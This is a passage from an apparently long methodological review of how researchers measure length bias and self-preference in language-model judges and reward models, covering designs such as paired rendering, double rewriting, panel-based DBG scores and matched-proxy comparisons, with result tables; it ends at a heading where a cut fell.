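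The political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer described the general problem in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023). Giving readers different texts at random identifies the effect of reading one text instead of another, but not the effect of a single property, such as an attack on an opponent in a campaign advertisement, because other properties may vary with it. Length has the same problem, since an experiment that changes an answer's length also changes other properties of the answer.

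### What else changes with length

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a résumé sway language models that screen job applicants, and length was one candidate. A language model wrote a longer and a shorter version of each résumé, and GPT-5.2 rated from 1 to 5 how well each pair isolated the intended feature. The researchers kept a feature only if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5.

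Three ways of changing length all failed. Adding three bullet points to every job, or cutting each job to one sentence, produced acceptable pairs 10% of the time. Inserting a summary of the applicant's teaching philosophy, or deleting whole sections, did so 28% of the time. Rewriting single bullet points as two long sentences or as five words did best, at 48%. By comparison, adding or removing "(he/him)" after the applicant's name produced acceptable pairs every time.

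The researchers then went through 40 of the résumé pairs from the first two methods line by line.

| Content | Added when lengthening | Removed when shortening |
|---|---|---|
| Job duties | 133 lines | 104 lines |
| Achievements with figures | 58 lines | 18 lines |
| Skills | 22 lines | 17 lines |
| Certifications | 4 lines | none listed |
| Entire jobs | none listed | 3 |

An employer would have good reason to prefer the longer résumés, so a model that did the same would not necessarily be biased. Also, most of the difference in length came from cutting, since the long versions had only 4.9% more characters than the originals, while the short ones had 34.9% fewer.

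These models were screening applicants rather than judging answers, but anyone who asks a language model for a longer or shorter answer faces the same difficulty. Researchers can learn about length bias from such an edit only if they have a reason to believe that $\Delta\theta$ is close to zero.

### Filler and elaboration

Repeating an answer's text makes it longer without adding information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) pasted together three copies of each GPT-4 answer and had GPT-4 compare the result with its ordinary answers. The tripled answers won less than half the time, as did answers GPT-4 wrote when told to include broad, unrelated details. Answers it wrote when asked to be thorough beat the ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones.

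Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting an answer's quality, as the judge sees it, into two parts. "Desirability" covers properties such as correctness and consistency, which do not depend on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, measured with conditional entropy, a statistic for how much a text contains beyond what the question makes predictable. An answer pasted three times contains no more information than the original and is less desirable, so it loses. Longer answers usually contain more information, which the researchers conclude is the main reason judges prefer them.

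The split explains why judges do not reward every kind of length, but it does not show how much of their preference for longer answers is bias, because that depends on how much the extra information should count. Hu and colleagues also built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a baseline answer of similar length. This keeps differences in length from deciding the comparison, but it also means AdapAlpaca cannot measure how a judge responds to them.

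Xu and colleagues found that two ways of adding words without facts can have opposite effects on the same judge. When they added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to an answer, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version in 100% of the pairs. When they padded answers with obvious filler, it penalised the longer version, though they give no figure for this. If $c$ depends only on the number of words, it has the same sign in both experiments, so at least one of the results must come mainly from something other than length, such as the tone of the added clauses or the obviousness of the filler.

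The researchers conclude that the bias concerns apparent substance rather than raw length, so their main experiments tracked elaboration instead of word counts. Whether a repetition is reworded may also matter. In early tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 wrongly favored a list that repeated its points in new words, whereas GPT-4 marked down word-for-word copies in Hu and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different judges, so this comparison is only suggestive.

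### Expansion alongside truncation

A judge that seems to dislike filler may simply dislike long answers. Researchers can check for this by adding pairs in which the longer answer is better. Soumik (2026), whose study has the same title as Shi and colleagues' *Judging the Judges*, used 50 expansion pairs and 25 truncation pairs. For the expansions, Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborated on a short answer without adding new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. For the truncations, Soumik cut a thorough answer of about 485 words to roughly 40% of its length, always at the end of a sentence.

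The expansion score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. It runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that calls every pair a tie scores 0. The last column shows how often the judge, given the plain prompt, picked the complete answer over the truncated one.

| Judge | Expansion, plain prompt | Expansion, step-by-step prompt | Complete answer picked |
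|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

The truncation results are most informative for GPT-4o and Claude. Neither clearly favoured the expansions under the plain prompt, yet both almost always chose the complete answer, so they were not avoiding answers just because they were longer. The results are much less informative for the Gemini models and Llama, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also get every truncation pair right.

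With 50 pairs, the expansion scores have a margin of error of up to 0.28 in either direction, depending on the number of ties. The preference for longer answers is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the true value behind Claude's −0.12 could easily be zero. The scores also depend on the prompt. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's score rose by 0.30 and Claude's by 0.18, and both became positive.

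In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer Gemini was told to expand came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored every verdict by which answer was actually longer. That is the right way to record length, but the score now combines pairs where the longer answer is the expansion with 16 where it is the original. Soumik had people compare the pairs that differed in formatting, but not the length pairs, so the claim that the expansions left quality unchanged rests on the instructions to Gemini.

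### The same content at two lengths

Paired rendering builds the assumption of equal quality into the statistical model. Researchers write each piece of content in a short and a long version and give both versions the same quality score $\theta_i$. When the judge compares the two, the score cancels. With $x = 1$ for the long version and $x = 0$ for the short one, the log-odds that the first-shown answer wins are

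$$\text{Long first: } \; (\theta_i + c) - \theta_i + k = c + k$$

$$\text{Short first: } \; \theta_i - (\theta_i + c) + k = -c + k$$

These are the equations from the order swap, with $c$ in place of the quality gap. Suppose the long version wins 83% of the time when it comes first, and the short version wins 40% of the time when it comes first. The log-odds are about 1.59 and −0.41. Half their difference gives a length bonus $c$ of 1, and half their sum gives a position bonus $k$ of 0.59.

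Comparisons between different contents help as well. If the judge compares the long version of content A with the short version of B, and then the short version of A with the long version of B, always with A first, the log-odds are

$$(\theta_A - \theta_B) + c + k \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\theta_A - \theta_B) - c + k$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves $2c$, whatever the quality of A and B.

Xu and colleagues tested the design on the verdicts that had given them a flat likelihood. They fitted each collection twice, once with a separate score for each answer and once with one score shared by the two versions that had the same content. The last two columns show how much the best fit changed, in nats, as $c$ varied over a range of two units.

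| Contents | Comparisons | Separate scores | Shared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0.0 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0.0 | 172.7 |

With shared scores, more comparisons make the estimate more precise. A difference of 10.8 nats means the verdicts are about 50,000 times as probable under the best value of $c$ in that range as under the worst.

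A prior can still distort the estimate of $c$, but researchers can now measure the distortion, because the verdicts have a best-fitting $c$ without any prior. With 40 contents, a weak prior on the quality scores moved the estimate by an average of 0.09 from that value, and priors 5 and 25 times as strong moved it by 0.30 and 0.66. The effect was smallest for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose verdicts depended almost entirely on elaboration and went against the more elaborate answer. Its estimate only went from −1.234 with the weakest prior to −1.211 with the strongest.

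Xu and colleagues describe paired rendering as restoring identification "rather than adding an assumption". This is too strong. Both columns of the table come from the same verdicts, so the whole increase from 0 to 172.7 nats comes from requiring the two versions to have equal quality. If the long version is really better or worse by $\Delta\theta$, the first pair of equations becomes

$$\Delta\theta + c + k \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(\Delta\theta + c) + k$$

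and the estimate is $\Delta\theta + c$. Suppose readers find the elaborations tiresome, so that $\Delta\theta$ is −0.5, and the judge's length bonus is 1. The experiment will then report a bonus of 0.5, and more contents will make that wrong figure more precise. The verdicts give no warning, because the fit is equally good either way. Any response to tone ends up in the estimate too.

Even so, the assumption behind paired rendering is easier to defend than the one behind a regression or a prior. Paired rendering assumes only that an edit leaves quality unchanged, and researchers can choose the edit and inspect the result. The other methods assume that quality and length are unrelated across answers written by other people or models. Xu and colleagues could defend their assumption well because they defined quality as true statements minus false ones, and their elaborations changed neither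 number. Editors of ordinary chatbot answers have no such count.

### Rewriting twice

Most researchers have a language model do the editing, and it often makes changes they didn't ask for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to remove some of these changes. It studies reward models, which score each answer numerically and are usually used to train other models, but the method also works for judges that compare two answers.

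Suppose GPT-4o lengthens a short answer and fixes its typos along the way. Comparing the original with the rewrite would credit length with the effect of better spelling. Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o shorten the rewrite again and compare the two rewrites with each other, leaving out the original. Both now have correct spelling. An originally long answer goes through the same steps in reverse. If $L$ means "make longer", $S$ means "make shorter" and $R$ is the reward model's score, the estimated effect for answer $y$ is

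$$R(L(y)) - R(S(L(y))) \quad \text{if } y \text{ was short}$$

$$R(L(S(y))) - R(S(y)) \quad \text{if } y \text{ was long}$$

The average over all answers is the estimated effect of length.

The researchers tested the method on a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to some of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. In one example, the reward model gave a misspelled review beginning "It wsa great" a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite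 method's error grew as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when lengthening an answer as when shortening it. The second is that the effects of the intended and unintended changes on the reward model's score add together, with no interaction. The unintended changes then contribute the same expected amount to both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. Reber and colleagues do not claim that these assumptions hold for every rewriter.

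The assumption that a rewrite has the same side effects in both directions is doubtful for length. GPT-4o may correct spelling whether it is told to lengthen or shorten an answer, but it is more likely to add an example when lengthening and to drop one when shortening. Rewriting twice therefore removes the part of $t$ that all rewrites share, but leaves any change in quality that comes with the extra words.

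Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and these show the difference between the two calculations. One short answer about computer drives had careless spelling and formatting. Its score rose from 0.134 to 0.174 when GPT-4o lengthened it and fell only to 0.163 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite suggests a length effect of 0.040, while comparing the two rewrites suggests 0.010. Over all eight answers, the average effect is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. The longer version scores higher in all eight cases by the first method but in only five by the second. Eight answers are far too few to estimate an effect, but they show how much of an apparent preference for length can come from the rewriting itself.

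Another of the eight began as a long answer. Its score fell from 0.137 to 0.113 when GPT-4o shortened it, then to 0.110 when GPT-4o lengthened it again. The score may not have recovered because GPT-4o, working from the short version, could not restore the details it had cut. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for originally long and originally short answers, because lengthening a condensed answer is a different edit from condensing an expanded one.

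On the full datasets, the researchers compared their estimates with those from the ordinary method, which subtracts the average score of short answers from that of long ones. The ordinary method gave much larger length effects for several leading reward models, and they suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. This does not show that length bias is small in general, because prompted judges may behave differently from reward models, and Xu and colleagues' elaborations are a different edit from GPT-4o's rewrites.

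The double-rewrite method can also change how well a fix for bias appears to work. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to reduce several biases of an earlier one, including length bias. By the double-rewrite estimate, the new model reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

### Asking people whether the edit changed quality

These designs all depend on $\Delta\theta$ being small, so researchers should measure it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers that a language model had made slightly longer or shorter. One original answer explains that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees must be in a forest. The longer version opens with "Looking carefully at the passage, we can see that" and adds similar phrases throughout, while the shorter version cuts the reasoning to a few terse sentences.

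Three raters from a group of six computer science graduate students compared each of 250 edited answers with its original on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), where 3 meant equivalent. The average was 3.01 for factual consistency, 2.98 for logic, 2.96 for completeness and 2.94 for overall quality. Raters judged the edited answer worse overall in only 6.3% of individual ratings.

Finding no significant difference would not prove that the answers were equally good, because a small study can miss a real difference. The researchers therefore also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than 0.30 points, a margin they chose. All four averages passed.

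Llama-3.1-8B, which scored the answers from 1 to 10, was more sensitive to length. Its average score was 5.84 for the originals, 6.00 for the longer versions and 5.24 for the shorter ones, so shortening lowered the score almost four times as much as lengthening raised it. The gain from lengthening ranged from 0.04 points on school mathematics problems to 0.32 on graduate-level science questions. The loss from shortening ranged from 0.39 on the mathematics problems to 0.82 on the science questions.

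The ratings make it unlikely that a real difference in quality explains the whole penalty, but they don't rule it out. A margin of 0.30 on the raters' scale covers the same share of the range as about 0.68 points on the judge's, which is more than the penalty of 0.60. This conversion is crude, though, and the observed average of 2.94 is much closer to 3 than the margin required. It is also unclear how many of the 250 edits lengthened the answer and how many shortened it. If raters liked the longer versions and disliked the shorter ones, the two effects would partly cancel in the average. The small share of "worse" ratings limits how large these effects could be, but separate averages for lengthening and shortening would show whether they exist.

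When an edit leaves quality unchanged, the experiment identifies $c + t$, the judge's response to that kind of edit. It cannot separate $c$ from $t$, because added words always have some tone and style. A result for empty elaborations is therefore little help in predicting how the judge will respond to filler, and neither result predicts how it will treat an answer that is longer because its author covered more cases. A researcher who uses such a result to correct ordinary comparisons has to assume that the extra words in those answers affect the judge in the same way as the ones the editor added.

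## Measuring self-preference against an outside standard of quality

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answer over a rival's. This rate rises with the judge's bias, but also with its skill at the task. Suppose a judge solves 90% of a set of problems and its rival solves 50%, independently of each other. Only the judge is right on 45% of the problems, only the rival is right on 5%, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 50%. An unbiased judge that always recognises the better answer, and picks at random when neither is better, would choose its own answer 45% + 25% = 70% of the time.

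With the weaker model as the judge instead, an unbiased judge would pick its own answer 30% of the time. If it picks its own answer in 60% of the equal pairs and in 20% of the pairs where only the rival is right, that rate rises to 44%. This is still much lower than the rate for the stronger, unbiased judge.

The rate also depends on the rival model. Chen, Wei and colleagues had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on problems with known solutions. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer 86% of the time against Mistral-7B and 16% against GPT-4o. Across the eleven judges, the average rate correlated at 0.80 with the number of problems the judge could solve. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) still report the rate for medical questions, but only as a secondary measure.

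### Why authorship cannot be swapped

Swapping the order of two answers changes their positions in the prompt but not their text. The equivalent test for authorship would keep the text and change its author, but unless the prompt includes the author's name, it would be identical to the original prompt. Having another model write a new answer changes the wording, and may change the quality too.

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* examines whether a model prefers a text because the model wrote it. When the answers are unlabelled, a judge can only favor its own through features they share with its other writing, such as style or line of reasoning. Some of those features may also make the answer better or worse, so we cannot separate self-preference from quality using one judge's verdicts, for the same reason that we cannot separate length from quality.

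To study self-preference, researchers can attach false authorship labels to answers, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) did in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, or show the same answer to several judges, as in *Who Judges Matters*. They can also leave the judge and the unlabelled answers unchanged and use another source to determine how good the answers were.

### Gold labels from a panel of models

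For open-ended questions, that source is usually a panel of other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who introduced the model with a quality gap $\delta$ and a bonus $b$ for the judge's own answer, subtract the panel's win rate from the judge's. They call the difference the DBG score, for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge":

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta_x + b_x) - \sigma(\delta_x)\big]$$

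Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over questions and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns log-odds into probabilities. If the judge gives itself no bonus, the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

The table shows four judges that each compared their own answers with Llama-3.1-70B's on 500 AlpacaEval questions. The gold label was the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

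| Judge | Judge picks its own answer | Panel picks that answer | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |

QwQ-32B picked itself far more often than the others, but the panel agreed with it almost every time. A score of two or three points could be due to chance, because the standard error is about 2 points if a judge and the panel disagree on a fifth of 500 questions.

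The score also shrinks when one model is much better than the other, because the curve is flat near its ends. Converting the win rates to log-odds, as if every question had the same quality gap, gives a bonus of about 0.09 for QwQ-32B and 0.19 for the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model's DBG score is eight times QwQ-32B's, but its bonus is only about twice as large.

The panel consists of language models too. If it also gives the judge's answers a bonus, the DBG score measures only the difference between the two bonuses. A judge and a panel that both overrate long, neatly formatted answers would produce a score near zero. Chen, Wang and colleagues kept the tested models out of the panel, but the panel used to test Google's Gemma-2 included Google's Gemini. Their derivation assumes that the biases of the panel's three models are small or cancel out.

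They checked the panel against people on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66% and the people gave it 63%, but they agreed on only 74 pairs. Disagreements do little harm if they cancel out in the average, but with 26 of them in 100 pairs, the gap between the two win rates has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The check would have revealed a large bias in the panel, but most of the scores in the table are smaller than the bias it could have missed.

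Even with perfect labels, the formula assumes that the judge sees the quality gap as clearly as the panel does. Suppose the panel prefers a weak model's answer 8% of the time, and the weak model picks at random when it judges. It chooses its own answer 50% of the time and gets a DBG score of 42 points, although it has no self-preference. The smallest judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 41.7 against Llama-3.1-70B. Random mistakes lower a strong model's score. If its answers deserve to win 90% of the time but mistakes lead it to pick them only 80% of the time, its score is −10, which could hide real self-preference. The finding that larger models have less self-preference may therefore partly reflect their greater accuracy as judges.

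Chen, Wang and colleagues had no probabilities for Claude 3.5 Haiku and left out the more than 45% of pairs whose verdict reversed with the order. Claude picked its own answer in 96.6% of the rest, compared with the panel's rate of 88.0%. They say this may be self-preference, but even that is doubtful, because keeping only consistent verdicts doubles the log-odds of a judge picking its own answer. An unbiased judge with an 88% chance of picking its own answer in any single verdict would pick it in about 98% of the remaining pairs.

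### Tasks with checkable answers

On mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, an answer key or a set of software tests can replace the panel. Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated two rates from the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. The share of deserved self-preference is how often the judge was correct when it picked its own answer. The rate of undeserved self-preference is how often it picked its own answer when only the rival's was correct. For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, these are the 97% and 86% mentioned at the start.

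Qwen's deserved share was also high on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge (84%), and in programming (85%). But these figures depend heavily on how often the judge's own answers were correct. If only the judge is correct in 90 pairs and only the rival in 10, a judge that always picks its own answer without reading either one has a deserved share of 90%.

The undeserved rate does not have this problem, because it uses only cases in which the judge should have picked the rival.

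| Judge | Task | Picks itself, all questions | Picks itself when only the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 55.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 52.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming | 30.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 38.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 57.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Programming | 35.1% | 44.1% |

Qwen's 86.2% is an equally weighted average over seven rivals. The rate was 100% for five of them and about 50% for the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. Most of the rivals were much weaker than Qwen and could have solved few of the problems Qwen got wrong, so some of the 100% rates are probably based on only a few cases.

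On mathematics and MMLU, models that solved more questions tended to have a higher undeserved rate. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as a bias that grows with ability. But the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard ones, and a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. A perfect judge would have an undeserved rate of zero and a coin toss would give 50%, but we can't infer from either figure what rate Qwen would have on these questions if it had no preference for itself.

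### Comparing with another model's wrong answer

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues supply the missing comparison. They start by splitting the gap between how often a judge votes for itself and how often it deserves to win. Let $w$ be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better, $v_1$ its average vote for itself on those questions, and $v_0$ its average vote for itself on the rest. A vote here is the probability that the judge gives to its own answer. Then

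$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{w v_1 + (1-w)\,v_0}_{\text{votes for itself}} - \;w = \underbrace{(1-w)\,v_0}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{w\,(1-v_1)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Suppose the judge's own answer is better on 80% of questions, and the judge votes for it 90% of the time on those questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Unearned credit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and unrecognised merit is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so they cancel and the total bias is zero. The DBG score measures this same total, so it can be zero for a judge that often votes for its own mistakes.

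Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on $v_0$, the judge's vote for its own answer when that answer is inferior. They look for a matched proxy, which is another model's answer to the same question that also lost to the same rival answer. In mathematics, for example, the judge compares the rival's correct solution first with its own wrong solution and then with the proxy's wrong solution. If it gives its own solution a 60% vote and the proxy's 50%, the excess is 10 percentage points. When several proxies are available, the researchers average the votes for them.

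If $d_i$ is the excess on example $i$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\mathrm{SD}(d)/\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average excess over $N$ examples and SD is the standard deviation. This is an ordinary paired t-test of whether the average is above zero. It pairs the votes by question, so a question that confuses the judge raises both votes and mostly cancels out.

The Bradley–Terry model shows what the subtraction leaves. Write $\theta_J$, $\theta_K$ and $\theta_R$ for how strong the judge's answer, the proxy and the rival's answer seem to this judge, apart from any bonus $b$ for its own work. The log-odds of a vote for the wrong answer are

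$$\text{Own answer: } \; \theta_J - \theta_R + b \qquad\qquad \text{Proxy: } \; \theta_K - \theta_R$$

The difference is $b + (\theta_J - \theta_K)$. The rival's answer cancels exactly, but the judge's and the proxy's answers cancel only if they seem equally strong. (The researchers subtract probabilities rather than log-odds, so even the rival's answer cancels only approximately.)

### How much self-preference remains

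Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including those by both Chen groups, and added proxies to each. Some results from their main table appear below, with the vote for proxies calculated from the other two figures.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own inferior answer | Vote for proxies | Excess | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
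| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

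Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% in mathematics is lower than the original study's 86.2%, partly because the two studies calculate the figure differently. Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities, while Chen, Wei and colleagues counted final verdicts and treated a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. Nearly two thirds of the 54.1% also appears for proxies. The remaining 20 points are statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 30 points when calculated from the reported p-value.

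Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers almost exactly the same vote as other models' inferior answers, about 50%. We would expect this from a judge that cannot tell the answers apart, which suggests that its DBG score of 41.7 came from poor judgment rather than a preference for its own answers.

In mathematics, seven of the eleven judges gave proxies a higher vote than their own wrong answers. Across all tasks, the excess was significantly above zero in 28 of the table's 54 combinations of judge and task. These tests may slightly overstate significance, because some AlpacaEval rows have more examples than the benchmark has questions, and examples that share a question are not independent.

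Across 37,448 pairs, Roytburg and colleagues report that about 89.6% of measured self-preference also appears for proxies, which leaves 10.4% as excess. A summary on the conference's website calls the 89.6% a share of "reported instances", but it matches the average reduction across the table's rows when each row counts equally and the four rows on news summaries are left out. Including those four rows raises the average to 93.5%.

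When a judge votes for proxies more often than for itself, the reduction exceeds 100%, which offsets smaller reductions elsewhere in the average. Capping every reduction at 100%, again without the news summaries, lowers the average to about 85%. The broad result still holds, but it does not mean that 90% of judges are unbiased, or that 90% of the verdicts in which a judge picked itself were correct.

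Comparison with proxies can also change the conclusion about whether a remedy works. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own mistakes less often when they reasoned step by step before deciding. For Qwen2.5-14B in mathematics, the rate fell from 59.5% to 27.0%. Roytburg and colleagues tested the same model and found that its excess over proxies was 18.4 points with reasoning and −2.8 without. The two tests used 122 and 28 examples, so the increase is uncertain. Still, reasoning can help a judge reject wrong answers in general without making it treat its own wrong answers like other models'.

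### Are the wrong answers equally bad?

A proxy only has to lose to the same rival answer, so its mistakes can be more or less obvious than the judge's. One wrong solution may contain a single slip in the last line, while another may make no sense from the start. If a strong judge makes subtle mistakes and its proxies make crude ones, $\theta_J - \theta_K$ is positive even when there is no self-preference. If the proxies' mistakes are subtler, the method hides a real bonus.

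In the news-summary results, GPT-4's proxies came from three newer models, Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B. According to GPT-5's labels, the proxies and GPT-4's own summaries lost to the same rival summaries, but the proxies may have lost by less. GPT-4's excess of −22.8 could therefore reflect better writing in the proxies, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries.

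Roytburg and colleagues made several checks. The judges' overall win rates correlated at 0.85 with their proxies' average win rates, so strong judges mostly had strong proxies. A judge that favored models from its own family would have voted for those proxies more often, hiding some of its self-preference, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. The average excess was also stable regardless of how many proxies an example had. None of these checks compares two particular wrong answers, but two stricter checks come closer. One kept only proxies that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, and the other used only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy.

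The table gives the average excess over mathematics, MMLU and programming, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All proxies | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Gemma-2-27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |

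The researchers conclude that their results hold whichever proxies they use. That is fair for Qwen2.5-72B, whose excess stays at least two standard errors above zero throughout, although it falls by more than a third. For Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, the excess over the two closest models could easily be zero. The excess changes sign in at least one of the checks for four of the eleven judges, mostly by small amounts. Gemma-2-27B has a negative average here but a positive excess on all three tasks in the main table, and this mismatch is unexplained.

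Another approach is to match answers by score. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers then measured how often a judge picked its own answer over an equally good one in both orders, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer in pairs written by other models.

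LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. In all, eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

These results depend on the scores. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. In a test on deliberately difficult cases, the method matched human groupings of equally good answers 80% of the time. Claude's low rate could therefore mean either that it underrates its own answers or that the scoring models overrated them. The baseline also doesn't remove the effect of other preferences, such as one for long answers. In pairs written by other models, either answer can be the designated one, so a preference for length mostly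 averages out. But if a judge's own answers are long, that preference would still favor them.

### When the judge shares the belief behind the error

A judge may also favour its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 15, the judge wrote 12 and the proxy wrote 20. If the judge works through the problem again and gets 12, it will pick its own answer over the correct one, but it has no such reason to pick the proxy's 20. The excess then arises because the judge agrees with the answer, and it might have picked 12 whoever had written it.

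Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found signs of both agreement and a preference for familiar writing. They gave five judges multiple-choice questions about long texts, with answers that combined a choice and an explanation. DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73% against the other models, compared with 66% based on the answer key. The researchers dropped pairs with inconsistent verdicts, which may explain part of that gap.

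Researchers first replaced two words in each judge's own explanation with synonyms. The judges then picked the rival more often when only the rival was right. The same replacements had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer, and human raters found no difference in quality over 500 examples. This suggests that the judges had responded partly to their own wording.

Mahbub and Feng tested whether style alone explains self-preference by having the judge paraphrase its rival's explanation, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. If it did, self-preference should have fallen further, but the judges picked their own wrong answers more often than before. The researchers suggest that, once the style was the same, the judges chose the answer they agreed with.

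Another test put the two influences in conflict by swapping the explanations, so that the rival's correct choice came with the judge's explanation and the judge's wrong choice came with the rival's. After the swap, the three stronger judges were more likely to pick the correct choice, while the weaker judges became less accurate.

The same-wrong-answer check by Roytburg and colleagues deals with part of this problem. When the judge and the proxy gave the same wrong answer, the judge's belief in that answer helps both equally, so any excess self-preference must come from something else, such as the explanation or the style. For Qwen2.5-72B the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, as one would expect if belief in the answer explained some of it, but for Llama-3.3-70B it rose from 4.4 to 13.5. The check uses only questions on which another model made the same mistake, so the change in questions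 may have moved both figures. The judge may also agree with its own steps more than with different steps that reach the same wrong answer.

Whether to count shared belief as self-preference depends on what the measurement is for. A company that wants to know whether a judge will inflate the judge's place in a ranking should count it, because the judge's wrong answers gain votes whatever the reason. A researcher who wants to know whether the judge responds to its own writing should remove shared belief by using proxies with the same wrong answer.

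## Measuring self-preference by changing the judge or the label

Researchers can also measure self-preference by keeping the answer the same and changing either the judge or the stated author. A difference between the verdicts then cannot come from the text. Matched proxies and the equal-quality pairs in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* change the answer instead, so they require outside evidence that the two answers are equally good.

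### The same answers, different judges

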